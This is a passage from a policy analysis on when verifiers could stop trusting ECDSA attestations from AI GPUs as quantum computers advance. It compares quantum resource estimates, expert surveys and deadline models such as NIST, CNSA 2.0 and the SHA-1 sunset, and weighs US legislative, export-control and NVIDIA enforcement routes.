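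Estonia's suspension took effect about a day after the government announced it. Most active users updated within months as a result, but the suspension overloaded the renewal system and cut people off from services. Some could switch to mobile-ID, a separate phone-based login, which gained 26,000 users in the first month. A customer whose whole GPU fleet failed attestation overnight would have to stop sending it secrets or trust it without proof. A planned closure avoids that choice if owners have time to move their most sensitive work to newer chips first.

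In the Intel, Google and Microsoft cases, nobody could calculate the old private keys from public information. Someone who stole an Android factory key could sign false attestations, but Google could revoke that key without retiring the old root. This is why Google can leave older phones on an RSA root and Microsoft can take years to ban an old certificate. Those delays don't show that verifiers could safely keep accepting ECDSA once a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) could calculate private keys from public ones.

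Even the Estonian case was easier to handle than a quantum attack would be. The researchers warned the government more than two months before the suspension, which gave the authority time to write the fix. There would be no such warning of a secret CRQC, so to be able to suspend ECDSA in an emergency, a verifier would need to enroll the replacement keys and test the renewal system beforehand.

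## Estimates of when attestations could be forged

Nobody knows when a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) will exist. Researchers can estimate how large it must be to recover a private key, and surveys collect opinions on how likely one is to exist by a given date. A regulator can combine the two to estimate roughly how much risk a cut-off date carries, as long as it states its assumptions.

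### The machine an attacker would need

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are easily disturbed, so for a long calculation the machine has to combine many *physical qubits* into each dependable *logical qubit*. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, which are three-qubit operations that take a lot of computing resources to perform reliably.

Much of the recent work builds on a Google-led estimate, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026). The team found that an attack on secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses, needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They assume a superconducting machine with one error per 1,000 physical operations and a control system that reacts in 10 microseconds. With a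 50% allowance for overhead, the two versions take 23 and 18 minutes on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits.

In the same month, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a much smaller but slower machine. It would hold single atoms in laser beams and move them around, which allows more compact error correction. Each round of error checking takes a millisecond, about a thousand times longer than on a superconducting chip. An attack on a 256-bit curve would take 264 days with about 12,000 atoms. With 26,000 atoms it could take 10 days if the machine can perform many gates in parallel, though the team calls this figure preliminary. The abstract gives "just a few days" for P-256, but the estimate uses Google's gate counts for secp256k1, which is easier to attack.

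In October, a team mostly from the hardware company Alice & Bob published estimates for the company's own technology, the cat qubit, which suppresses one of the two main types of error by design. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough upper bound of 30,000 qubits and one hour for breaking secp256k1.

| Estimate for a 256-bit curve | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time per key | Assumption not yet achieved |
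|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Present quality at a far larger scale |
| Cain and colleagues, smaller | Neutral atoms | About 12,000 | 264 days | Error checks every millisecond at that scale |
| Cain and colleagues, faster | Neutral atoms | About 26,000 | 10 days | The same, with many gates in parallel |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | At most 30,000 | 1 hour | About 100 years between bit flips in a qubit |

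All three teams include people who build the kind of machine they describe, so they have reason to be optimistic about it.

Speed matters less for attestations than for Bitcoin, where a thief may have only minutes to forge a payment before the network records the real one. A chip's device key and the intermediate keys above it stay the same for years, so an attacker could use the 264-day machine to break one intermediate key and still have time to forge attestations with it. A cut-off date therefore has to come before the first machine that can break these keys, even if that machine is slow.

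### Improvements since the spring

Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits, the detailed sequences of gates, to avoid helping attackers, and published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. By June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) had presented circuits with about 1.5% more qubits than theirs and 6.5 to 10% fewer gates in the main step of the attack. Withholding the details gained little time, but if other teams also stop publishing, outsiders may no longer know how small a machine the attack could require.

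*Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of logical qubits needed to 835 in July, but its circuit uses about 2 billion Toffoli gates. Running the circuit on Cain and colleagues' smaller machine, where each gate takes about a quarter of a second, would take roughly 16 years, so a record low qubit count doesn't necessarily bring a practical attack closer.

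*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the newest result, from November, splits the attack into 102 shorter runs of 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million gates each. The machine has to keep its qubits free of errors only until the end of a run, so a less reliable machine would be enough. Total computation rises almost ninefold compared with the paper's baseline, but at Google's assumed speed the attack would still take only about five hours. The largest run shrinks by a factor of 3.87. The paper proves that, within the limits it sets on total work, splitting alone can shrink that run by a factor of at most 1.86. The rest of the reduction comes from more efficient arithmetic, some of which uses symmetries that secp256k1 has and P-384 lacks.

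### The extra cost of P-384

NVIDIA's GPUs probably use P-384, and none of these teams gives a full estimate for it. A rough one is possible from how the cost grows with the length of the key:

1. *Logical qubits.* The number grows roughly in proportion to the key length, so 384 bits need about 1.5 times as many as 256. *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2017) has figures for both sizes, 2,330 and 3,484, which give the same ratio.
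2. *Toffoli gates.* The attack consists of repeated additions of points on the curve. Each addition costs about 1.5² = 2.25 times as much, and there are 1.5 times as many, which makes 3.4 times in total. The 2017 gate counts rise 3.6 times, so 3.5 is a reasonable middle value.
3. *The type of curve.* Schrottenloher's cheapest circuits exploit the special form of the prime number behind secp256k1. His version for any prime needs about 1.5 times as many gates, 84 million or 106 million depending on the number of qubits.

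Scaling up Schrottenloher's general circuits gives about 1,800 logical qubits with 370 million gates, or 2,200 with 295 million. On Google's superconducting machine, recovering a P-384 key would take 75 to 90 minutes. The calculation would need perhaps 750,000 to a million physical qubits, since a longer calculation also needs somewhat stronger error correction. Such a machine could recover about 6,000 device keys a year. At the speed of Cain and colleagues' smaller machine, one key would take about three years, and the machine would need more atoms to store the extra logical qubits.

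The absolute numbers in the 2017 paper are long out of date, so this section uses only the ratios. Even if the result is wrong by a factor of two, P-384 would delay forgery only slightly, because anyone who can build half a million good qubits can probably build a million soon afterwards. A regulator therefore shouldn't set a later date for P-384 chips than for P-256 ones.

### How far present machines fall short

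The largest machines in 2026 have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), and experiments have demonstrated up to about a hundred logical qubits. Google's design needs several hundred times as many physical qubits, and an attack on P-384 needs about eighteen times as many logical qubits. The logical qubit count understates the difficulty, because those qubits must also stay reliable through a very long calculation. By Guang and colleagues' measure, a P-384 attack in one run would need an error rate well below one per 660 billion steps for each logical qubit. Cain and colleagues report that neutral-atom experiments have achieved error-corrected computing with up to 500 atoms, and that an array has trapped 6,100 atoms but did not compute with them.

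The required size is uncertain too. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) gives a few hundred thousand to a few million physical qubits as a reasonable range for a large general-purpose machine. *Quantum Horizon* cites a 2022 estimate of 317 million to break secp256k1 within an hour. The estimates have fallen mainly because of better algorithms and error correction, which can improve without new hardware. Babbush and colleagues think elliptic curves may have more room for such savings than RSA, because fewer people have worked on them.

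Sceptics reply that all of this is theory and that quantum computers have hardly factored anything. In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog* (2025), Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus argued that the published records used numbers chosen to be easy to factor, or left most of the work to an ordinary computer. They matched the records using the home computer, abacus and dog named in the title. On this view, organisations are spending heavily against a threat that has shown no measurable progress, while ordinary security flaws do damage every day.

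Small factorisations are a poor gauge of progress, though the sceptics are right about the records. Pappalardo and colleagues explain that attacking RSA-2048 takes billions of logical operations, whereas a machine without error correction can perform only thousands. The records will stay tiny until error correction works at scale. The same machine could then move from small numbers to real keys with few steps in between. One would therefore expect the records to stay flat whether a CRQC is five or thirty years away. The sceptics have a stronger case on engineering. For example, Pappalardo and colleagues concede that the stability they assume is far beyond anything measured so far.

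They also propose a better milestone, which is solving a 512-bit version of a related problem. Ordinary computers can already solve it, but a quantum computer would need all the components of the RSA attack to do so, though only 208 logical qubits. A regulator could use this milestone as the test that Wilson's "or sooner" clause for SHA-1 lacked. However, it might be reached too late to replace any hardware, and a secret programme would not announce reaching it.

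### Expert surveys and the dates organisations have chosen

The best-known survey is the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report*, which Michele Mosca and Marco Piani produce for the Global Risk Institute. For the 2024 edition, they asked 32 experts how likely it was that, by various dates, a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. The experts chose from ranges of probability. For the next ten years, the average was 19% using the low end of each range and 34% using the high end. Individual answers varied widely.

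The sample is small, many of the experts work in the field, and Mosca's company sells help with the migration. The survey also predates the 2026 estimates. The survey's question is too strict for attestations, because a machine that took months would not count but could still recover an intermediate key. RSA-2048 is otherwise a reasonable proxy for P-384, which needs more logical qubits in most designs but far fewer gates. The averages don't support Savage's statement that most estimates put the first CRQC in or before 2030.

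Some organisations have set earlier dates than the survey might suggest. Google and Cloudflare aim to finish their migrations in 2029. The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises on security in the financial sector, suggests 2030 to 2032 for the most sensitive systems. These dates are close to the US government's 2031 deadline for its most important systems and well before NIST's 2035. They are not predictions that a CRQC will exist by then. An organisation that can switch mainly by updating software loses little by finishing early, so it can choose a date at which the risk is still small. Moving early would cost the owner of ECDSA-only chips much more.

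### Mosca's rule for signatures

Under Mosca's rule, which NIST uses in its 2024 draft, the time that data must stay secure (*X*) plus the time the migration takes (*Y*) must be less than the time until a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists (*Z*). For a fresh attestation, *X* is close to zero, so the cut-off only has to come before a CRQC exists.

For a stored report, *X* is how long the report must remain convincing as evidence. The full rule applies unless the verifier adds a post-quantum timestamp before *Z*, which removes *X* from the rule.

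### Choosing a date for a 10% or a 50% risk

Suppose a regulator plans from the start of 2027 and puts the chance of a CRQC within ten years at 30%, which is inside the survey's range. To find the risk for other dates, it also has to assume how that chance is spread over time. If the chance is the same every year, the probability of a CRQC after *t* years is 1 − 0.7^(*t*/10). If the yearly chance starts near zero and rises steadily, the probability is 1 − 0.7^((*t*/10)²). The second assumption fits better because present machines are still far from being CRQCs.

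| Chance that a CRQC exists before the cut-off | Cut-off if the yearly chance is constant | Cut-off if the yearly chance rises |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | End of 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| 30% | End of 2036 | End of 2036 |
| 50% | Mid-2046 | Late 2040 |

The same forecast therefore supports a cut-off in 2032 or 2040, depending on how much risk the regulator accepts. A cut-off at the 50% date, which people often quote as "when experts expect" a CRQC, has an even chance of coming too late. The 10% date also depends heavily on how the risk is assumed to change over time, which can't be determined from the experts' ten-year average.

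Suppose the maker sells its last ECDSA-only GPU at the end of 2029 and owners keep their GPUs for five years. If everyone waits for the old chips to wear out, *Y* is eight years and the last one retires at the end of 2034. The chance that a CRQC exists by then is 20% if the yearly chance rises and 25% if it is constant. To keep the risk to 10%, verifiers would have to refuse the newest of these chips two and a half years before they retire if the yearly chance rises, and on the day they are sold if it is constant.

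Stored reports are much easier to protect. Suppose a report is made at the end of 2030 and an auditor may need it until the end of 2040. If the verifier timestamps it immediately, the chance that a CRQC existed early enough to undermine it is 6% to 13%. Without a timestamp, the chance that it loses its value before the auditor finishes with it is 39% to 50%.

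## The three models applied to AI chip attestations

A regulator that has decided how much risk to accept still needs someone to make verifiers refuse the old chips. In the United States, Congress, the export-control authorities and the chip makers could each do this. In late 2026, all three took steps towards tighter checks on chips abroad, though they were concerned about smuggling rather than quantum computers.

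### Who could impose a date

Congress could act through the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China and other restricted destinations. A House committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). By November, the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose consent the negotiators needed agreed to include it in the final package with few changes, according to unnamed sources in Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to vote on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

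In June, Huizenga (2026), one of the sponsors, proposed wording for the House version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Department of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits, location checks over a network and periodic "attestations", in which a trusted company states that it can account for all its chips. Signatures made by the chips themselves would matter for the location checks.

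In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes. Signals travel at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the answer came from within 1,500 kilometres. The signature identifies the chip, so someone who had recovered the chip's private key could use an ordinary computer near the server to answer for a chip in another country. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank report, says makers could add these checks cheaply and through software alone. A software-only check would normally rely on the key the chip already has, which today is probably an ECDSA key.

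Huizenga's wording would at first give Commerce little support for a post-quantum rule. The first mechanisms only have to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, and in late 2026 a chip with an ECDSA key would probably pass that test. The text also states that it does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A new key in the fuses is a physical change, so a chipmaker could argue that Congress did not mean to require one.

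Within two years of enactment, and then every year for three years, Commerce would have to assess whether chips need better mechanisms, and it could require them up to two years after an assessment. If the bill became law in December 2026, a requirement based on the first assessment could arrive as late as December 2030. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects to this four-year worst case. The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore work as an issuance stop for foreign sales and would not affect a chip that stayed with the same owner. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

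Export licences could be a faster route. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, put a new rule into force on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. They also need one for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, so it could announce a date from which it will license only chips with a post-quantum device key.

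The rule also imposes duties on companies that hold the chips after export, including foreign data-centre operators, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Those duties could support a cut-off date as well as an issuance stop. But BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its regulations, so a court might not accept the wider reading. BIS's announcement (2026) also describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Companies and the public can comment until about 18 January 2027, so anyone who wants licences to mention signature algorithms can ask for that.

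NVIDIA could act without waiting for either. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, will have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. An open-source program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to an NVIDIA service, and on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs it also uses cryptographic attestation (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). By changing the rules of that service, NVIDIA could refuse old signatures from many foreign data centres at once. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has not given a start date for the requirement or any penalty for ignoring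 it.

Governments that signed an agreement on AI could write into it a date for ending trust in chip attestations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could help verify how a cluster is set up, limit how many accelerators are connected, and report their own location. An inspecting government would need to be able to trust the signatures on such reports for as long as the agreement lasted.

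Calls to replace vulnerable hardware are easier to find than deadlines for rejecting its attestations. Savage, for example, wants owners to replace their hardware soon but doesn't say when verifiers should stop accepting attestations from hardware that hasn't been replaced. OMB's memorandum does set deadlines for device attestation, but only within federal agencies.

### One fleet under each set of dates

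How a deadline affects owners depends on when they bought their chips. Suppose a maker sells a GPU with only a P-384 device key, at a steady rate, from the start of 2025 to the end of 2027. On 1 January 2028, it replaces this GPU with one that uses ML-DSA-87 for its device key and for every certificate up to the root. Owners run each GPU for five years. On 1 January 2027, a regulator announces that all verifiers must follow one of the three models, even where that model would not bind them in reality.

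NIST, the NSA and the 2026 executive order provide calendar dates. The SHA-1 sunset provides lengths of notice instead, so the table counts Microsoft's notice periods of 26 and 42 months and Google's of 16 and 29 months from 1 January 2027.

| Model | Issuance stop | Cut-off | Usable years if sold at the start of 2026 | Usable years if sold at the end of 2027 | Share of the fleet's attesting life lost |
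|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | End of 2035 | End of 2035 | 5 | 5 | None |
| Executive order | None | End of 2031 | 5 | 4 | 3% |
| CNSA 2.0 | 1 January 2027 | End of 2030 | 5 | 3, if an exception allows the sale | 5%, or 13% with sales in 2027 |
| SHA-1, Microsoft's notice | March 2029 | July 2030 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 21% |
| SHA-1, Google's notice | May 2028 | June 2029 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 42% |

The last column shows the total years in which working GPUs can no longer attest, divided by five times the number of GPUs sold. The cut-off for CNSA 2.0 is its 2030 phase-out, since these GPUs can't support the new algorithms.

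NIST's cut-off would let owners keep every working GPU, but it comes later than they need. Owners retire the last old GPU at the end of 2032. For the next three years, verifiers would still accept P-384 signatures even though no genuine chip in the fleet made them, which would help only forgers. If the chance of a CRQC within ten years is 30% and the yearly chance rises steadily, the chance that one exists is 12% by the end of 2032 and 25% by the end of 2035. A regulator could therefore roughly halve the risk by moving the cut-off three years earlier, and owners would still lose no working GPUs.

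On the same forecast, the risk at the cut-off is about 9% under the executive order, 6% under CNSA 2.0, and 2% to 4% with the SHA-1 notice periods. The SHA-1 periods carry the least risk, but the owner of a GPU from late 2027 would get less than a year and a half of attestations from a machine built to last five years. Notice of 29 months was generous for website owners, who could simply replace a certificate.

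Only CNSA 2.0 stops issuance early enough to change what the maker sells, because the maker drops the old model at the end of 2027 anyway. But that stop comes a year too early, so a buyer who followed the rule during 2027 would have no compliant GPU to buy and would have to wait or ask for an exception. The later stops would still be useful because they would give the maker a strong reason not to delay the successor. If the successor slipped by 18 months, to July 2029, a stop in May 2028 would leave the maker with nothing to sell for 14 months.

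The result depends on the assumption that GPUs stay in use for five years. If owners kept them for seven, the last would retire at the end of 2034, still before NIST's deadline, but the executive order's deadline would cut three years from the life of the newest GPUs instead of one.

### Setting, announcing and enforcing the date

| | NIST | CNSA 2.0 | Browsers and SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the date | A policy target from 2022 | Equipment that stays in service for decades | Cheaper attacks, and the time sites needed to switch |
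| Stages | Deprecated, then disallowed | New purchases, phase-out, exclusive use | Issuance stop, warnings, refusal |
| Record so far | Earlier dates slipped by three to five years where many products depended on the old algorithm | No date in the current schedule has arrived | Microsoft refused old certificates four months late |
| Who decides on old equipment | The data owner, until 2035 | The system's authorising official, who reports deviations to the NSA | The browser maker |

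None of these dates was chosen with fused keys in mind. Owners retire the last old chip with such a key at *S* + *L*, where *S* is the date of the last sale and *L* is the number of years owners keep a chip. After a date *D*, the regulator considers the risk of forgery too high. If *S* + *L* comes before *D*, the cut-off can fall at *S* + *L* and nobody loses a working chip. If it comes later, the last of these chips sold must stop attesting early or the regulator must accept more risk.

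In the example, *S* + *L* is the end of 2032. With a 10% limit on risk and the same forecast, *D* is the middle of 2032, so the newest GPUs would lose about half a year. Every further year of sales would add a year to that loss. A regulator can do little about *D* or *L*, but it can make *S* earlier. Stopping issuance doesn't protect any chip from forgery, but it reduces the loss from an early cut-off more than anything else the regulator controls. These results depend on the forecast. If the yearly chance of a CRQC is constant, *D* is the end of 2029 and the newest GPUs would lose three of their five years.

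A fixed latest date for the issuance stop would limit the maker's ability to postpone it. If the stop were tied only to the successor's launch, say three months after it so that buyers always have something to buy, the maker could delay the stop by delaying the launch. CNSA 2.0 and NIST are good models for a fixed date because their dates do not depend on news of a product or a breakthrough.

Notice is most useful to people who haven't bought yet. A buyer who hears of the rule in 2027 can ask for a lower price or wait a year for the successor, but someone who bought in 2025 can do neither. To act on the notice, buyers have to know which kind of key a GPU contains, which makers often don't publish. The White House has ordered the Department of Homeland Security to publish, by 19 March 2027, the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of a product's cryptography that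 software can assess automatically. If GPU makers had to provide one that covered the device key and every certificate above it, a buyer could look up the cut-off before paying.

The regulator could also announce different dates for different uses, as OMB did for federal systems. Verifiers might stop accepting attestations from the old GPUs at the end of 2030 for checks between rival governments, at the end of 2031 for very valuable secrets such as the weights of an unreleased model, and at the end of 2032 for everything else. An owner could then move an ageing GPU to less sensitive work instead of losing all use of its attestations on one day.

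Owners will take a date seriously only if they expect it to hold. An owner who expects a delay has reason to buy old GPUs at a discount, and those GPUs then become a reason to delay. The Chip Security Act is a discouraging precedent because its deadlines slipped before anyone had to meet them. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, while the March 2026 version gave it a year. The March version also made it optional for Commerce to require improved mechanisms, which had been a duty. It did require the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it belonged, but under Huizenga's June wording the rule only "may" do so. The NSA's revocation of old waivers is a better example, although the agency has yet to test its own dates for post-quantum algorithms.

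The browsers' approach to enforcement suits attestations best, because a verification service can refuse every old GPU on the same day, wherever it is. NIST's approach relies on the data owner, which may be the company under inspection, and purchasing rules don't affect GPUs already in use. The regulator still needs a purchasing rule, because without one the successor may not be available in time.

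### Owners who would gain from a forgery

A chip's owner may have a lot to gain from a forged report, whereas a website owner had no use for a forged SHA-1 certificate for their own site. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Smugglers who could forge location reports could sell GPUs there while the GPUs still appeared to be in a Malaysian data centre. Smugglers are unlikely to own a CRQC, but a government that wanted the chips might have one and could give them the signing keys.

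So although good faith justified an exception for Worldpay, it can't justify one when the verifier's purpose is to check the owner. A regulator should not rely on signatures alone. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. This attack needs no quantum computer and would work on ML-DSA keys as well as ECDSA ones, so a cut-off date, which deals only with the quantum attack, would not prevent it.

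Old GPUs can't get a new fused key, but the regulator can record them while their signatures can still be trusted. Huizenga's text would allow Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip with its location and user, and IAPS recommends a central registry alongside location checks. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. If the registry also stored a hash of every device certificate, with a post-quantum timestamp, a GPU invented by a forger would have no entry. A forger could still impersonate a real GPU, so the registry would protect the count of chips but not the live check.

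Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by a "fingerprint" of its hardware instead of by a key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. If the registry held a fingerprint of every old GPU, an inspector could check that the GPU in a rack was the one registered. It is much less clear that this would work over a network, where an owner could try to replay an old measurement or simulate one. The method needs testing on thousands of GPUs, and against people trying to cheat, before a regulator relies on it to extend a cut-off date.

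A fused ML-DSA key is just as hard to replace as a fused ECDSA key, so the maker of a new chip should leave a way to create and enrol another key later. Hybrid signatures that combine the two algorithms would guard against a flaw in the ML-DSA code, but only until somebody has a quantum computer that can break ECDSA.

### One maker, and holders in other countries

Several browser makers took part in the SHA-1 sunset, and the others could embarrass a slow one. NVIDIA both sells the GPUs and runs the main verification service, and it may want to postpone a cut-off to spare its customers. It could also want a cut-off that is too early, since it could sell replacements for GPUs that can no longer attest. In the example, Google's notice period would cut the fleet's attesting life by 42%, and customers could make up much of that loss by ordering the successor.

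Someone other than the maker should therefore choose the retirement date, even if the maker carries out the retirement. The CA/Browser Forum's SHA-1 ballot, for example, needed yes votes from at least two thirds of the certificate authorities and more than half of the browser makers, so neither group could pass it alone. A similar body for AI chips could require separate majorities of chip makers and of the customers and regulators who depend on the attestations. It would decide more slowly than Commerce, but it could cover countries where Commerce has no authority.

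An outside body would still depend on makers for technical information, so it should ask for evidence. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. NVIDIA then made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate. The earlier objection may have been sincere, and the tool may not work well against a determined smuggler. But if the industry says it can't meet a deadline, the regulator should ask to see the engineering schedule and have an independent verifier check a sample of the same reports.

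Browsers could enforce their deadlines on websites anywhere, because the visitor's own computer did the checking. A foreign company that uses its GPUs only for its own work has no such visitor, so a failed attestation doesn't affect it unless somebody attaches a consequence. Exporters could refuse to supply successor GPUs until the company had replaced or accounted for its old ones. Customers in other countries could stop renting from it. Under Huizenga's wording, breaking the chip-security rules would count as a violation of US export-control law, which matters to a company that does business with the United States. These measures would not deter a buyer of smuggled GPUs who never expected to get another licence.

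Rival governments would have to write the deadline into their agreement, because neither would let the other's agencies set it. They might also disagree about the replacement algorithm. The White House has told the State Department to encourage other countries to adopt NIST's post-quantum algorithms, but a rival may distrust any algorithm that American agencies recommend. A chip could instead attach two post-quantum signatures to its report, one for each government, using a scheme that government trusts. Each government would check its own signature, but the report would be larger and the design more complicated. This would only work for chips that have not been made yet, so the governments would have to rely on inspections for existing chips.

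### GPUs that work but can no longer attest

When Chrome rejected a certificate, the site's owner lost visitors until installing a new one, but a GPU keeps computing after a verifier rejects its reports. An owner with something to hide might even welcome the cut-off as an official reason for having no valid attestations. In the example, a third of the old GPUs would still be working at the executive order's deadline at the end of 2031, and they would all become unverified that day.

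After the cut-off, the verifier could keep asking the old GPUs for reports without counting a pass as proof, since a forger would make sure that the report passed. A GPU that failed the check, stopped answering or answered from two places would still deserve attention, and continuing to ask would take almost no effort. Switching the old GPUs off is not an obvious alternative, because Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch" and the owners would have done nothing wrong.

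Inspections would have to replace the proof that the signatures used to give. Inspectors could check a random sample of GPUs from the registry. If an owner had removed 1% of a large fleet, a sample of 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But inspectors would have to arrive without much warning. Rehman objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which would allow an owner to move things before the inspectors came. An owner with several sites could also carry GPUs from one to the next, so inspectors would have to visit all the sites at the same time or seal the racks.

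This would be expensive for thousands of small owners, and some of them will ask for an exception instead. The SHA-1 exceptions stayed manageable because they named particular servers and ended on a fixed date. An exception for old GPUs could likewise list each GPU by its registry entry, apply to only one verifier, and end within a year. At the end of 2031, no GPU in the example has more than a year of its planned life left, so the maker could also accept the remaining ones as trade-ins for their successors. If the maker had to offer this whenever it asked for a later date, it would have a reason to ask less often.
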